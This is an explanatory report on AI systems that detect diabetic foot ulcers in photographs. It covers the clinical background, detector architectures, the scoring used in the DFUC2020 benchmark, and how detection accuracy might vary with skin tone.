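# Detecting diabetic foot ulcers from photographs with AI, and whether accuracy holds across skin tones and clinical settings

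## What is a diabetic foot ulcer, and why look for one in a photograph?

A diabetic foot ulcer is an open wound on the foot of a person with diabetes, usually caused by nerve damage, poor blood flow or both. Armstrong, Tan and colleagues (2023), in their clinical review *Diabetic Foot Ulcers*, estimate that these ulcers affect about 18.6 million people worldwide each year. Many of them cannot feel the wound, so it can grow for some time before anyone looks at it. Over the past decade, researchers have built machine-vision systems that find these wounds in ordinary colour photographs, including phone photographs, in the hope that treatment will start sooner. It is still unclear whether a system that does well on photographs from one clinic does as well on darker skin, in another hospital or in a patient's home.

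### How an ulcer forms

*Etiology, Epidemiology, and Disparities in the Burden of Diabetic Foot Ulcers* (McDermott, Fang and colleagues, 2022) defines an ulcer as a break through the outer layer of the skin, the epidermis, and at least part of the layer beneath it, the dermis. A callus, a blister or a patch of warmth or redness over closed skin counts as "pre-ulcerative", meaning there is no ulcer yet but the risk of one is high.

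Diabetic foot ulcers usually begin with neuropathy, the nerve damage that follows years of high blood sugar. The foot loses feeling, so the person no longer gets the normal warning from pain and heat. Damage to the nerves that control the muscles makes some muscles waste more than others, so the toes claw, the foot changes shape, and body weight lands on new points. Damage to the autonomic nerves, which control functions such as sweating, leaves the skin dry and liable to crack.

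Callus builds up where the foot bears the most pressure, and repeated impact from walking can make the tissue underneath bleed. When a clinician pares the callus away, a full-thickness ulcer may already be there. A photograph taken beforehand would have shown only hard skin. Other ulcers begin with a tight shoe, a burn, an ingrown nail or a sharp object that the person did not feel.

About half of people with an ulcer have peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs and feet. The resulting shortage of blood, called ischaemia, seldom opens the wound by itself, according to *Collagen–ORC Versus Standard Treatment in Diabetic Foot Ulcers*, a review of trials of a wound dressing, but it starves the tissue of oxygen and slows healing. McDermott and colleagues class about 35% of ulcers as purely neuropathic, 15% as purely ischaemic and 50% as mixed. These types look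 different, which matters for a system that has only the image. A neuropathic ulcer is typically round and "punched out", on a weight-bearing part of the sole, with thick callus around it. Ischaemic and mixed ulcers tend to be irregular, often with a pale or dead base, or to sit on spots that rub, such as the tops of the toe joints.

Bacteria infect 50% to 60% of ulcers. Doctors diagnose infection mainly by looking at and feeling the foot for signs such as swelling, pus and erythema (redness from inflammation, which is harder to see on dark skin). An infection can spread to the bone, and about 20% of moderate to severe infections lead to amputation. The other main cause of amputation is gangrene, the death of tissue. A minor amputation removes toes or part of the foot, and a major one is made above the ankle. To prevent amputation, clinicians cut away dead tissue (debridement), take the patient's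 weight off the wound, treat any infection and, where they can, restore the blood supply. The risk of amputation rises steeply with severity. Armstrong and colleagues cite one-year rates of 0%, 8%, 11% and 38% across the four stages of a scale that combines wound, ischaemia (poor blood supply) and infection.

### What ulcers cost in limbs, lives and money

Between 19% and 34% of people with diabetes develop a foot ulcer in their lifetime, and about a fifth of those who do will have an amputation, usually a minor one. Only 30% to 40% of ulcers heal within 12 weeks. After healing, 42% of patients have another ulcer within a year and 65% within five years. Many of the feet a monitoring system assesses will therefore have scars, callus or missing toes from earlier ulcers.

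Amputation rates differ by race and ethnicity. Among 92,929 people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had a new ulcer or foot infection, the long-term rate of major amputation was 1.5% for white patients, 2.1% for Hispanic patients, 3.8% for Black patients and 5.1% for Native American patients. McDermott and colleagues also report that Black and Hispanic adults are more likely to have an advanced ulcer by the time of diagnosis, and they suspect that both unequal access to care and biased practice contribute. Race is only a rough proxy for skin tone, but a system that missed more ulcers on dark skin would fail many of the patients who are already diagnosed late.

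Published mortality figures vary. The 2023 review by Armstrong and colleagues gives a five-year death rate of about 30% after an ulcer, McDermott and colleagues give 50% to 70%, and *Mortality rates in people presenting with a new diabetes-related foot ulcer*, a cohort study from England and Wales, cites about 40%. Differences between patient groups probably explain some of the spread, since even the one-year figures vary. In the audit data for England and Wales, 14.4% of patients died within a year of presenting with a new ulcer, according to the American College of Physicians' *Diabetes-related foot ulcers associated with high short-term mortality rates* (2024). Among 66,323 US veterans, the figure was about 19%.

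The outlook is much worse after a major amputation. *Mortality and re-amputation rate of major amputations in diabetic foot disease* (Chan, Kafagi and Pillai, 2026) covers 88 studies and reports that 36% of patients died within one year and 69% within five. These are weighted averages, because the studies differed too much for a formal meta-analysis, so the paper's decimal places mean little and are omitted here. However, the 2023 review also reports a five-year rate above 70%.

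It is hard to say how much of this mortality is due to the ulcer itself. In *Five year mortality and direct costs of care*, Armstrong, Swerdlow and colleagues (2020) attribute an important part of it to the heart and kidney disease that these patients often have, but argue that ulcers and amputations also independently raise the risk of death. Finding every ulcer on its first day would probably still leave much of the mortality, so saving limbs is a stronger reason for early detection than preventing deaths.

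Cost is another reason to look for ulcers. *The cost of diabetic foot ulcers and amputations* (2019) estimates that ulcers and amputations cost the National Health Service in England £837 million to £962 million in 2014–15, or 0.8% to 0.9% of its budget, with more than 90% spent on ulcers. US estimates vary far more. The 2023 review gives $9 billion to $13 billion a year for treating ulcers, whereas the 2020 paper attributes roughly $80 billion, about a third of all direct spending on diabetes, to diabetic foot disease. The larger figure covers a broader set of conditions, but that alone may not explain the gap.

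### How people find ulcers now

The routine check is an annual foot examination by a primary care clinician or a podiatrist (a foot specialist). The examiner looks for broken skin, feels for pulses, and tests sensation by pressing a nylon filament against several places on the foot or by holding a vibrating tuning fork to it. The result determines when the next check is due. About 79% of people with diabetes are in the lowest risk group and come back in a year, but someone with a past ulcer should come back every one to three months.

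Between visits, patients have to inspect their own feet, which may give no sign that anything is wrong. McDermott and colleagues describe the usual failure, in which the patient doesn't notice a small wound, keeps walking on it, and is diagnosed late.

After an ulcer is noticed, the patient still has to reach a specialist. In England and Wales, most people with a new ulcer cannot refer themselves to a specialist foot service and need a health professional, usually their general practitioner, to do it, according to NHS England's *National Diabetes Foot Care Audit 2020 to 2025*. Longer delays at this stage are associated with worse outcomes. NHS England's *National Diabetes Foot Care Audit 2018 to 2023* reports that 56.1% of patients who referred themselves were alive and free of ulcers 12 weeks after their first specialist assessment, compared with 51.0% of those seen within two days of referral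 and 36.3% of those who waited more than two months. Including self-referred patients makes the association look stronger, because they have usually had an ulcer before and know the clinic. The steady decline among referred patients is harder to attribute to such differences.

### Where a photograph could help

A photograph could be useful at three points along this path, and at each of them it would do a different job.

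At home, an AI system that detects ulcers in photographs could replace or back up self-inspection. Some specialists already check patients' photographs without AI. MDedge, a medical news outlet, describes a patient on a camping trip whose podiatrist, David Armstrong, remotely cleared him to stay there and come in the following Tuesday. Armstrong also studies these "foot selfies". An automated system would do the first check, which matters most for people who have no specialist to send a picture to.

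A general clinic would probably use AI detection for triage, to decide who needs a specialist and how soon. *A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage* (Ather, Fatima and Oropeza Rodríguez, 2026) describes a system that sorts a photograph into one of seven classes, including "no ulcer", and estimates severity. It runs entirely on a phone in about a third of a second.

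In specialist follow-up, the ulcer has already been found, and the clinician wants to know whether it is shrinking. *AI-Based Models for Diabetic Foot Ulcer Assessment* (Zulfiqar, Yusuf and colleagues, 2026), a review of 46 studies, describes manual assessment as slow, dependent on the assessor's experience and often inaccurate when done on paper. A series of photographs, measured the same way each time, could be more consistent.

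None of these uses replaces the examination. A colour photograph cannot show whether the foot has a pulse or has lost feeling, and it is a poor guide to whether a wound reaches the bone.

The jobs correspond to three separate tasks in machine vision, which Kairys, Pauliukiene and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Home-Based Diabetic Foot Ulcer Monitoring*, keep apart in their review:

- **Classification** gives a whole image, or a cropped patch of one, a single label, such as "ulcer" or "normal", or "infected" or "not infected".
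- **Detection** finds each ulcer in a whole photograph and draws a box around it.
- **Segmentation** marks every pixel that belongs to the wound, from which software can work out its area if the scale of the image is known.

Readers can easily mistake a score on one task for a score on another. For example, a classifier that works on cropped patches starts from a picture that somebody has already centred on the suspicious spot. Its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would do with a patient's snapshot of a whole foot on a bathroom floor, where finding the spot is most of the difficulty.

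### Finding an ulcer and predicting one

All three tasks concern a wound that already exists. Thermal imaging usually aims instead to find the inflammation that comes before the skin breaks. The basic method compares the same place on both feet and treats a difference of more than about 2 °C as a warning. Acting on such warnings appears to prevent ulcers. In the trials that the 2023 review summarises, 18.7% of patients who measured their skin temperature and rested the foot when they found a hot spot developed an ulcer, compared with 30.8% of those who received usual care. The 2020 paper mentions a temperature-sensing bathmat that detected ulcers five weeks before a clinician knew about them.

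Research on thermal cameras is less settled. Mrowiec, Kasprzyk-Kucewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Use of thermal imaging in the detection of the diabetic foot*, reviewed 49 studies and found small samples and no standard way of taking the images. Comparing the left foot with the right also fails when one foot is missing or both have the same problem. Papers in this area, including that review, often use "detection" to mean early warning. In this report, the word refers only to finding an ulcer that is present. An ordinary photograph may well show a callus or a blister, but a system trained to find open wounds is not trained to flag them.

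### What counts as a good result

Suppose a system examines 1,000 photographs, each of a different person's foot, and a specialist then examines every foot in person. The counts below are invented.

| | Ulcer present | No ulcer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of ulcers that the system finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. **Specificity** is the share of ulcer-free feet that it correctly does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. **Precision** is the share of alarms that are real ulcers, here 90 of 135, or 67%. **Prevalence** is how common ulcers are in the group, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, precision falls as ulcers become rarer.

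Most systems produce a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more ulcers but also causes more false alarms, so the choice depends on how harmful a missed ulcer is compared with a false alarm.

A false alarm causes the patient some worry, a journey and perhaps a few days off their feet. It also takes up a scarce specialist appointment. According to NHS England's *National Diabetes Foot Care Audit 2020 to 2025*, specialists saw only 20.2% of referred patients within three days in 2024–25. If a third of alarms are false, as in the table, some people with real ulcers will wait longer to be seen.

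A patient with a missed ulcer keeps putting weight on it, and it may become infected. A severe ulcer puts the limb at risk, and Armstrong and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it costs at least ten times as much to treat as an early one in almost every country studied. The harm from a miss also depends on who else checks the foot. In a specialist clinic, the podiatrist examining the foot will probably see the wound anyway. At home, a patient who feels no pain and has had an all-clear from a phone has little reason to check again, and may be worse off than if they had never taken the picture.

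## How does a system find an ulcer in a photograph?

A 640-by-480 photograph of an ulcer on the ball of a foot contains 307,200 pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. A detector turns these 921,600 numbers into a short list of boxes around possible ulcers, each box with a score between 0 and 1. Nearly all current detectors use a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that come from training on examples.

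Engineers used to choose the calculations by hand. Goyal, Reeves and colleagues (2018) built such a system for comparison in *Robust Methods for Real-time Diabetic Foot Ulcer Detection and Localization*. It computed 209 measures of colour, edges and texture for each patch of the photograph, and a simple classifier used them to label the patch. The system was very slow and reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 70.3%, which measures how well a system finds ulcers without raising false alarms. The study's neural networks reached 85% to 92%.

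### Photographs and expert boxes

Much of the research on ulcer detection relies on photographs from one English hospital trust, Lancashire Teaching Hospitals. Cassidy, Reeves and colleagues (2020) describe in *DFUC 2020* the 4,000 photographs they released for the first Diabetic Foot Ulcers Grand Challenge, half for training and half for testing. Medical photographers took the pictures at clinic appointments with three cameras, from 30 to 40 cm away, using room light and avoiding flash. A podiatrist and a consultant physician then drew a box around each ulcer and settled any disagreements between themselves. Each box is stored as four numbers, the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges.

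The 2,000 training photographs contain 2,496 ulcers, half of which take up less than 2% of the picture. In the example photograph, that is a patch smaller than about 78 by 78 pixels.

Boxes are quick to draw, but a rectangle around an irregular wound also takes in healthy skin and sometimes part of a toenail, and the label doesn't mark which pixels are wound. Everything outside the boxes counts as background. Every training photograph in this set contains an ulcer, so a network trained on it alone gets no examples of feet without one.

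### Measuring the overlap of two boxes

Training and scoring both require a measure of how well two boxes agree. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose the expert's box runs from 20 to 60 pixels across and from 20 to 50 pixels down. The detector's box runs from 30 to 70 across and from 25 to 55 down. Each box is 40 by 30, or 1,200 pixels. The boxes overlap from 30 to 60 across and from 25 to 50 down, an area of 30 × 25 = 750 pixels. Together they cover 1,200 + 1,200 − 750 = 1,650 pixels, so the IoU is 750 / 1,650, or about 0.45.

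DFUC2020 applied the usual rule that a box is correct if its IoU with the expert's box is at least 0.5. The box above fails, so it counts as both a missed ulcer and a false alarm, even though a clinician would probably say that it had found the wound. The same error of 10 pixels across and 5 down on an ulcer of 200 by 150 pixels would give an IoU of about 0.85, so the rule is much stricter for small ulcers.

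In *Deep Learning in Diabetic Foot Ulcers Detection*, Yap, Hachiuma and colleagues (2021) compared the leading entries to the challenge and also tried lower IoU thresholds. The detector with the highest mAP found 1,612 of the 2,097 ulcers in the test set at an IoU of 0.5, and 1,883 at 0.3. More than half of the ulcers it missed at 0.5 therefore had a box in roughly the right place.

### Starting from everyday photographs

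Two thousand photographs are too few to set millions of weights from scratch. Developers therefore start with a network already trained on everyday pictures and continue its training on photographs of feet, which is called transfer learning. Goyal and colleagues first copied the image-processing layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.5 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then took the weights of a complete detector trained on MS-COCO, which has more than 80,000 photographs of 90 kinds of object. Neither collection is medical, but edges, textures and changes of colour occur in all photographs.

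In one entry to the 2020 challenge, pretraining increased the number of ulcers found from 1,493 to 1,523 and reduced the number of false boxes from 1,089 to 820. Recent systems use networks pretrained on much larger image collections. *WoundNet-Ensemble* (2025), a wound classifier, uses DINOv2, a network that learned from 142 million images without human labels. Its developers kept the early layers fixed and retrained only the later ones on wound images.

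Developers also get more from a small collection by randomly altering its photographs during training, which is called augmentation. The software may flip, rotate or blur a photograph, or change its brightness and colours. If the change moves the foot, the software moves the expert's box to match. One team in the 2020 challenge shifted red, green and blue values by up to 10 units on a scale of 0 to 255 to imitate differences in lighting.

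Augmentation does not always help. In the entry described above, adding artificially blurred copies cut false boxes from 820 to 764 and led to five more ulcers being found. Blending two photographs into one, which works well for everyday objects, led to 92 fewer ulcers being found and 141 more false boxes. In *TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025), a study of ulcer segmentation, augmentation had no significant effect on photographs from the same source as the training set. Such photographs are perhaps the wrong test, since augmentation is meant to prepare a network for photographs that differ from those it was trained on.

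### Faster R-CNN, step by step

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a design that works in two stages. The first proposes regions that might contain an object, and the second decides what each region contains. Goyal and colleagues later put this design on a phone, and a modified version had the highest mAP in the 2020 challenge.

The system first extracts features from the photograph by passing it through layers of convolution. A convolution slides a small window, typically 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the values in the window by a set of weights and adds up the results. One set of weights might give a high total where light skin meets a dark edge, and another where red meets yellow. The next layer does the same to the totals from the first, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

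The grid shrinks along the way. In Ren and colleagues' version, neighbouring positions in the final grid, called the feature map, are 16 pixels apart in the image. At its original size, the example photograph becomes a grid of 40 by 30 positions, each with a few hundred numbers that describe its surroundings.

**Proposing regions.** At each position, the network starts from nine preset boxes called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which gives 10,800 anchors for the example photograph. For each anchor, a small network computes a score for whether it contains any object, and four corrections to improve its fit.

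Suppose the expert's box is 120 by 100 pixels with its centre at (320, 250), and one anchor is 128 by 128 with its centre at (324, 248). The anchor covers the whole of the expert's box, so their IoU is 12,000 / 16,384, or 0.73. The corrections for position are the distances between the centres divided by the anchor's width or height:

- across: (320 − 324) / 128 = −0.03
- down: (250 − 248) / 128 = 0.02

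The corrections for size are the logarithms of the ratios:

- width: log(120 / 128) = −0.06
- height: log(100 / 128) = −0.25

Each correction is relative to the anchor's size, so the same values correspond to the same proportional error on small and large ulcers.

During training, an anchor counts as positive if its IoU with an expert's box is above 0.7, or if no other anchor fits that box better. It counts as background if its IoU with every expert's box is below 0.3, and the software ignores the anchors in between. The software samples only 256 anchors per photograph, at most half of them positive, because thousands of background anchors would otherwise outweigh the few that lie on an ulcer. The training error is a penalty for wrong scores plus a penalty for wrong corrections, which applies only to positive anchors. The procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this error, then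 moves on to the next photographs.

The network removes proposals that nearly duplicate one another and passes up to 300 of the rest to the second stage. For each proposal, this stage cuts the matching area out of the feature map and resizes it to a standard shape. One set of layers then scores the area as ulcer or background, and another corrects the box again. Because the two stages share one feature map, proposing regions added only about 10 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the earlier method, which used a separate program.

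Ren and colleagues also switched off parts of the first stage to see what each contributed, testing on everyday photographs. Choosing 100 proposals at random instead of by score lowered mAP from 55.1% to 44.6%. Leaving the anchors uncorrected lowered it from 56.8% to 52.1%.

### Merging boxes and setting the threshold

The raw output usually has several boxes on the same ulcer. The standard remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it is above a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest box that remains. If two ulcers are close together, a low limit can delete the box on one of them. One team in the 2020 challenge set the limit at 0.30, reasoning that separate wounds on a foot are usually well apart. Another deleted only boxes that overlapped by more than 80%, but this still removed 19 correct boxes along with 58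 false ones.

The last step discards every box whose score is below the confidence threshold. The table shows how this and similar steps affected the results of three systems in the comparison by Yap and colleagues, on a test set with 2,097 ulcers.

| System | Ulcers found | False boxes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, boxes with any score | 1,433 | 551 |
| YOLOv3, boxes scoring at least 0.3 | 1,386 | 490 |
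| EfficientDet, raw output | 1,626 | 770 |
| EfficientDet, overlaps removed, threshold 0.5 | 1,593 | 594 |
| Best single Faster R-CNN | 1,612 | 628 |
| Five different detectors combined | 1,277 | 198 |

Each of these steps removes false boxes but also discards some real ulcers. With EfficientDet, the step removed 176 false boxes and lost 33 ulcers, so it is worthwhile as long as a missed ulcer does less than about five times the harm of a false alarm. The break-even ratio is only about 1.3 for YOLOv3, and about the same for combining five detectors. Scores such as F1 don't show this trade-off because they weigh the two kinds of error in a fixed way. In home use, a missed ulcer may well be more than five times as harmful as a false alarm, in which case even the EfficientDet step does more harm than good.

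Thresholds can't be directly compared between systems. The entries used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that boxes scoring 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Different thresholds also make designs harder to compare. The YOLOv5 entry drew the fewest false boxes of any single design in the main comparison, but its team had also set the highest threshold. Another team kept a low-scoring box if it was the only one on the photograph, which avoids giving an all-clear on weak evidence.

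### One-stage detectors, deformable convolution and transformers

YOLO, short for "you only look once", drops the separate proposal stage and uses one network to compute boxes and class scores for the whole photograph in a single pass. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, reported that it processed 45 images per second. Compared with other detectors of the time, YOLO placed its boxes less precisely but mistook background for objects less often. Later versions detect objects at several scales, which helps with small ulcers.

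EfficientDet also works in one pass. It combines feature maps at several resolutions, because fine grids suit small wounds and coarse grids suit large ones, and it learns how much weight to give each map. It comes in eight sizes for different hardware. *A Refined Deep Learning Architecture for Diabetic Foot Ulcers Detection* (Goyal and Hassanpour, 2020) adapts it for foot photographs.

A Faster R-CNN with deformable convolutions achieved the highest mAP in the 2020 challenge. An ordinary 3 by 3 convolution reads nine points in a fixed square. *Deformable Convolutional Networks* (2017) explains that a deformable convolution first computes a sideways and a vertical shift for each point, so the points can spread out or bend to follow a shape. *Deformable ConvNets v2* (2018) adds a weight for each point, which lets the network play down the less useful ones. In the challenge, the deformable version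 found 100 more ulcers than plain Faster R-CNN and drew 55 fewer false boxes. It was rare for a change to reduce both kinds of error, and this one makes sense for wounds with irregular outlines on curved feet.

Training can also miss small ulcers. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note that in earlier YOLO versions, an object smaller than the spacing of the finest grid may get no positive training examples. YOLO26 guarantees such objects some examples. It also has a second output branch that learns to produce one box per object, so it no longer needs non-maximum suppression.

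Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use a calculation called attention to determine how much each patch should influence the description of every other patch. Information from the heel can then affect the description of a toe in one step, whereas convolution passes it along through many layers. Some transformer detectors also produce a fixed number of boxes and match them one-to-one with objects during training, which avoids duplicate detections.

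Several recent systems for foot ulcers use transformers for other tasks. The phone system by Ather and colleagues combines convolution with a transformer, but it is a classifier and draws no boxes. In *AI‐Powered Detection and Segmentation of Diabetic Foot Ulcers*, Alzubaidi, Bridges and Gu use a transformer to flag suspicious photographs and a second network to outline the affected area. When Asare and colleagues removed the transformer from their segmentation network, accuracy on similar photographs did not change significantly. These studies are not good evidence that transformers find more foot ulcers than older designs.

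### Typical errors

The training photographs explain many of the mistakes, although some of the explanations are partly guesswork.

Detectors in the 2020 challenge wrongly marked malformed toenails and a painted toenail as ulcers. One team noted that whitened nails resemble wounds and that some ulcers lie on or beside a nail. The boxes experts draw around ulcers sometimes include part of a toenail, so the network is trained on some nail texture labeled "ulcer".

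Clinic photographs used to train a network include many examples of fresh blood inside the boxes that mark ulcers, especially after a clinician has cut away dead tissue. The best Faster R-CNN marked blood in the background as an ulcer. The YOLOv5 entry did not mark a blood stain on a dressing in another photograph, so detectors do not always make this error.

Folded amputation scars, cracks and newly grown skin have the edges and pink colour of a shallow wound. Callus surrounds many ulcers, so it often appears in or next to a bounding box.

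Blur smooths out the sharp changes that convolutions respond to, until a small wound looks like a stain. This explanation has the best support because training on blurred copies of photographs reduced errors.

Healthy feet and other skin diseases are also a problem because they appeared in the test set but not in the training set. One team added 60 stock photographs of healthy feet to its training images. False boxes fell from 618 to 565, but the system also found ten fewer ulcers. Yap and colleagues suggest finding the foot first and searching only within it, which should reduce false boxes on background objects but not on toenails.

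Some apparent errors come from the labels. Experts may reasonably draw one box or three around a wound in several parts, and the detector's score drops if its boxes don't match theirs. A detection that looks wrong at first glance can also be correct. *Protocol for metadata and image collection at diabetic foot ulcer clinics* shows a detector trained on a Canadian collection marking an ulcer that was still under a thin layer of skin, though this is a single picture.

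### Running on a phone or in the cloud

Goyal and colleagues compared four detectors on 1,775 photographs. The times below are for a desktop graphics card.

| Detector | Time per photograph | File size | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD with MobileNet (one-stage) | 28 ms | 22.6 MB | 84.9% |
| SSD with InceptionV2 (one-stage) | 37 ms | 53.5 MB | 87.2% |
| Faster R-CNN with InceptionV2 | 48 ms | 52.2 MB | 91.8% |
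| R-FCN with ResNet101 (two-stage) | 90 ms | 199.1 MB | 90.6% |

The team split the data by photograph rather than by patient, so pictures of the same foot may have been in both the training and test sets. If so, all four scores are too high, though the ranking may still hold.

In a test on 30 people, an app using Faster R-CNN on a mid-range Samsung phone found the ulcer in 8 of the 10 people who had one and raised no false alarms on the other 20. Because only ten people had ulcers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

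Alternatively, the phone can send the photograph to a server. Cassidy, Reeves and colleagues (2022), in *A Cloud-Based Deep Learning Framework for Remote Detection of Diabetic Foot Ulcers*, argue that this lets patients with old phones use the newest models, makes combining several models practical, and protects the model from being copied. However, this approach needs a network connection. In their trial in two English hospitals, a result took about six seconds on average, but hospital Wi-Fi sometimes slowed uploads or disconnected the phone. Sending a photograph of a patient's foot to a server also raises privacy questions that a local app avoids.

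Phones and small models have both improved, so there is less reason to run detection in the cloud. The system by Ather and colleagues, for instance, needs no server even to generate its explanations. According to *YOLO26* (2025), a benchmarking paper, the smallest YOLO26 model runs up to 43% faster on an ordinary processor than earlier versions. Jocher and colleagues note that transformer detectors are often harder to move to a phone because many depend on large pretrained networks or unusual operations.

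Goyal and colleagues found that their detectors struggled with very small ulcers and with ulcers close in colour to the surrounding skin, and that the two one-stage models struggled most.

### Where colour enters the computation

The first convolution works directly on the photograph's red, green and blue values. The invented values below, on a scale of 0 to 255, show why the surrounding skin matters.

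| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | 150 | 60 | 55 |
| Light skin | 224 | 180 | 160 |
| Dark skin | 100 | 70 | 55 |

A set of weights might subtract the red value inside the wound from the red value of the skin beside it. The result is 224 − 150 = 74 on light skin and 100 − 150 = −50 on dark skin. Most networks of this kind then turn negative results into zero, so the signal on dark skin disappears. The same calculation for green gives 120 on light skin and 10 on dark skin.

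A real network has many sets of weights, and some will respond where red increases from skin to wound. Whether later layers treat that response as a sign of an ulcer depends on how often it occurred inside the experts' boxes during training. Texture and shape also help, and they depend less on skin colour. The example therefore shows how a gap in accuracy between skin tones could arise, but it isn't evidence that the gap exists.

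Low contrast is a known problem in detecting other wounds too. *Automated multi-class wound assessment using dedicated instance segmentation models* (2026) suggests that its models may have missed burns because of unclear edges or low contrast with the surrounding skin.

Changing the colours during training is a poor substitute for photographs of dark skin. If software multiplies every value in the light-skinned example by 0.45, the skin becomes (101, 81, 72), close to the dark skin in the table. But the ulcer becomes (68, 27, 25), which is still darker than the skin around it, whereas the ulcer on the real dark skin is brighter in red than its surroundings. The result resembles a light-skinned foot in a dim room. The colour changes used in practice are also smaller than this. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Foot Ulcer Staging* (2026), for example, varies brightness, contrast and saturation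 by 20%.

Goyal and Hassanpour corrected the colour of their photographs with Shades of Gray, which estimates the colour of the light from a kind of average over the whole picture and then removes it. This helps when cameras and lamps differ. But when a foot fills most of the frame, skin dominates the average, and the method may remove some of the skin's own colour along with the lighting.

Finally, differences in contrast can affect which ulcers score above the threshold. Suppose a detector gives a typical ulcer a score of 0.65 on light skin and 0.45 on dark skin, while healthy skin of either tone scores about 0.1. The detector separates wounds from healthy skin in both groups, but with a single threshold of 0.5 it would miss the typical ulcer on dark skin.

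## How accurate are these systems on benchmark images?

Published scores for foot ulcer systems vary widely. *Advances in the application of artificial intelligence-driven multi-modal imaging technologies*, a 2026 review, lists one classifier with an accuracy of 99.05% on 6,963 images of foot skin and another with 99.33% on 3,000 images. *Advances in Image-Based Diagnosis of Diabetic Foot Ulcers* (Alhasson and Alharbi, 2025) reports accuracies between 88% and 97% across more than 100 studies. The best detector in the 2020 Diabetic Foot Ulcers Grand Challenge (DFUC2020) had a mean average precision (mAP) of only 0.69.

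These figures come from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is the usual score for classification, and mAP is a score for detection. Scores also depend on the choice of test photographs, and some of the highest are probably inflated because the test photographs closely resemble the training ones.

### The 2020 detection challenge

A benchmark lets researchers compare systems on the same set of photographs, using agreed answers and a fixed scoring rule. Eleven teams competed on the DFUC2020 benchmark, whose organisers kept the answers to the 2,000 test photographs private.

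The best detector was the deformable Faster R-CNN, which found 1,612 of the 2,097 ulcers and drew 628 false boxes, or 2,240 boxes in all. The scores that Yap and colleagues report follow from these counts:

- sensitivity: 1,612 / 2,097 = 0.769
- precision: 1,612 / 2,240 = 0.720
- F1 score: 2 × 1,612 / (2,240 + 2,097) = 0.743

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it stays close to the lower of the two. For a detector with perfect precision that found only 10% of ulcers, the ordinary average of the two would be 0.55, but the F1 score would be 0.18.

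All three scores depend on the minimum intersection over union (IoU), which the organisers set at 0.5, following work on everyday objects. Some medical imaging studies use 0.4. The table also shows scores for lower minimums, calculated from Yap and colleagues' counts on the assumption that the detector's 2,240 boxes stay the same.

| Minimum IoU | Ulcers found | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 score |
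|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,612 | 0.769 | 0.720 | 0.743 |
| 0.4 | 1,743 | 0.831 | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| 0.3 | 1,883 | 0.898 | 0.841 | 0.868 |

The detector is the same in every row. For a patient who only needs to know whether to call the clinic, the bottom row probably describes its accuracy more fairly.

The scores are also calculated per ulcer, not per patient. If a foot has three ulcers and the system finds two, the third counts as a miss, but the patient is still flagged. So the share of patients with ulcers that the detector would flag may well be higher than 77%. The rate of false alarms per patient is harder to work out, because some of the 628 false boxes are on feet that also have a real ulcer. The published counts also do not give the specificity, which a screening service would need.

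### What mAP adds

Precision and sensitivity describe a detector at one confidence threshold, while mean average precision (mAP) summarises its performance across all thresholds. The scoring software ranks every predicted box in the test set from most to least confident, then goes down the list, recalculating precision and sensitivity at each box. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against sensitivity. mAP is the mean of the average precisions for each kind of object, so when ulcers are the only kind, the two are the same.

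Suppose a test set has five ulcers, and two detectors each draw five boxes, three of them correct. Both have a precision, sensitivity and F1 score of 0.6. Detector A gives its three correct boxes the highest confidence scores. Precision is 1 at each of them, and each ulcer found adds 0.2 to sensitivity, so the area under its precision-sensitivity curve is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.60. Detector B's correct boxes rank first, third and fifth, where precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so its area is 0.2 × (1 + 0.67 + 0.6) = 0.45. Detector B is worse at scoring real ulcers above false alarms, which F1 does not measure.

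In DFUC2020, EfficientDet had an F1 score of 0.744, almost identical to the deformable Faster R-CNN's 0.743, but its mAP was only 0.569. The organisers treated the two measures as equally important and declared two winners.

The precision-recall curve ends at the sensitivity the detector reaches with all its boxes, so mAP can't be much higher than that sensitivity. A detector that finds 77% of ulcers has a ceiling of about 0.77, so an mAP of 0.694 is closer to the maximum than it looks. Discarding uncertain boxes before scoring lowers the ceiling, and when the YOLOv3 team removed boxes that scored below 0.3, its mAP fell from 0.600 to 0.584. A clinic has to choose one threshold and would discard the boxes below it, so mAP is more useful for choosing between detectors than for predicting how one will perform in use.

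### Sorting patches and searching photographs

Many of the highest accuracies come from tests on cropped patches. *DFU-GCNet*, for example, is a classifier that its developers tested on 1,055 patches, 543 of healthy skin and 512 of ulcers.

A whole photograph contains many patches. Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of ulcer patches and 99% of healthy ones, and software applies it to 100 patches of a photograph, one of which shows an ulcer. It will nearly always find the ulcer, but it will also raise 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 false alarms per photograph on average. Only about half of its alarms will be real, because healthy patches outnumber ulcer patches 99 to 1. If the errors are independent, about 63% of photographs will have at least one false alarm.

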